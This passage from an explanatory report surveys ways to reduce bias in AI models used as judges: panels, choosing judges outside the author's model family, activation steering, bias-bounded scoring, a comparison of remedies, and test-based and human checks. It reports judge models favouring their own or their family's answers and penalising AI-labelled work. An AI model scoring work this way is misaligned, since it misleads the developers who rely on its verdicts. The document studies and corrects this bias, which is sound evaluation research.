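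These studies measured mistakes about content, but the same reasoning applies to author bias. The bias in a panel's average score is the average of its members' biases. Popov's three judges penalised AI names about equally in his second study, so averaging their scores would leave the penalty almost unchanged. A panel can reduce self-preference more, because each judge favours a different author.

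Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjusted each judge's ratings towards the consensus of ten judges. A small neural network made the adjustments, based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Before the adjustment, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share, and a penalty for AI work could be such a bias.

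### Choosing judges from outside the family

Many judges favour work from their own model family, so a developer should exclude judges from the author's family and any model known to have supplied the author's training data. If the authors come from several families, excluding judges separately for each author gives each one a different panel, and an author with a strict panel will look worse than one with a lenient panel. Using the same outside judges for every author avoids this. If no good outside judge exists, the analysis has to adjust for each judge's strictness.

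Using judges from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. The three most correlated pairs each paired judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

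Measuring the correlation is therefore better than assuming it from the developers' names. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilized at about 200 items with known answers. Swapping author labels on the same items would show whether the candidate judges also share an author bias.

### Changing the judge's activations

A developer using an open-weight judge can try to intervene inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* recorded activations for the same answers with and without irrelevant cues, including the "GPT-4:" and "GPT-2:" labels and statements about the author's social identity. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction.

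If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *v* is the direction for a particular cue, steering replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* lowered the scores of answers without the cue, as if the unfavourable cue had been there. A negative *α* brought the scores of answers with the cue back to nearly their original level. Random directions of the same strength had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result did not come from merely disturbing the model.

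The paper presents steering as a test of what causes biased scores, not as a remedy. The steering tests covered only three kinds of unfavourable cue, and the direction for one kind worked much less well on another. To use steering as a remedy, a developer would need to know which cue was present and when to correct for it. A developer could instead use the same measurements to flag verdicts that may be biased. On three new benchmarks, a simple predictor based on them detected which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A pipeline could send the flagged verdicts to another judge without altering any scores.

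Barzdukas and colleagues tested steering on the Llama judge that had not responded to a reminder. Three of their four steering vectors reversed 97% of its unjustified votes for its own summaries, while further training with DPO reversed 49%. But one of the successful vectors also reversed 93% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. It seems to have replaced Llama's preference for its own work with a preference for GPT-3.5's. Another reversed about half of the correct verdicts, both those for Llama's summaries and those for GPT-3.5's, so neither vector made Llama a better judge.

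Retraining the judge is a more expensive alternative. Demir and colleagues penalized unequal rewards across race and gender, and their penalty might be adapted to stated author labels.

### A limit on how far a cue can move the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal guarantee. Let *D* be a fixed batch of answers and *D*′ the same batch after a random, irrelevant change to one answer, such as new formatting. If *M* gives the final scores for the whole batch, the guarantee is

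P(‖*M*(*D*) − *M*(*D*′)‖ > *τ*) ≤ *δ*

The double bars denote the overall distance between the two sets of scores. With *τ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.01, the change has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than half a point.

To obtain this guarantee, the developer makes many such changes and calculates the typical (root-mean-square) shift Δ. The method requires

*τ* > Δ × √(2/*δ*)

With the values above, Δ must be less than about 0.035. If it is larger, the method can pull all the scores towards a central value until it is small enough. The method then adds random noise.

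For a label that typically moves a score by 0.12 points, the scores would have to shrink to less than 30% of their original spread. A real difference of one point between two patches would then shrink to less than 0.3 points, so the label's effect would be just as large relative to differences in quality. The noise doesn't reduce the bias either, since the theorem only sets a maximum for it and any smaller amount satisfies the same guarantee. The noise is useful for showing that close scores are uncertain.

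On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, the adjusted scores of four judges correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. The tests covered whether formatting affected the judges and whether their overall verdicts followed from their scores on separate criteria. They did not include author labels.

The guarantee covers only the batch and the kinds of change that the developer measured, plus unknown biases whose effects are no larger than the measured ones, so it does not cover a new batch or a stronger cue. *D*′ is also defined to differ from *D* in only one answer, whereas an author's name usually affects all of that author's answers. A judge can also meet the condition and still be consistently wrong.

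### Which remedies held up in a direct comparison?

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five judge models, including a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the order of the answers, and panels. One combination asked for reasoning and rubric scores, then repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order. On 400 comparisons with human verdicts, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%.

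These two gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the abstract, Soumik counts a third gain, from step-by-step reasoning with Claude (58.0% to 65.2%), but it remains significant under only one of the paper's two statistical methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gain from any strategy on these comparisons.

On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers and declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. A label swap that declared a tie whenever the verdict flipped would have the same weakness, which is a reason to average scores instead.

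The study did not test stated author labels. It measured self-preference using unlabelled answers from different models, but most of those scores appear only in its released data. Its closest evidence on how a remedy affects an author cue is about formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 is always choosing markdown, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. An author who habitually uses markdown would still keep most of the advantage.

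### Tests, reference answers and human checks

A judge's opinion of the author matters less when the work can be checked without the judge. For the retry patch, a test can simulate a failing network and count the attempts. If the program tries a sixth time, the patch fails, no matter who wrote it. The judge then only has to assess what the test can't check, such as readability.

A reference answer helps in a similar way. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, it widened the gap between judges' scores for right and wrong answers, and a wider gap is harder for a label to close. But evidence is not enough if the judge can overrule it, as Brown and colleagues' judges did when they deferred to a mistaken expert. A pipeline can treat a failed test as final, or lock the judge's findings before the verdict, as in Proof-Before-Preference.

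Where no test or reference exists, people can check a random sample of the verdicts, and the developer can use the sample to correct the judge's overall results:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all items + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample

For example, a judge passes 70% of an agent's 1,000 patches, and reviewers check 100 of the 1,000 without seeing the author's name. They reject 10 that the judge passed and pass 2 that it rejected. The corrected pass rate is 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many checks. Each author needs a separate sample, because the judge may overrate one author's patches and underrate another's.

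Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of human-checked answers needed. A team that would need 1,000 human verdicts without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.
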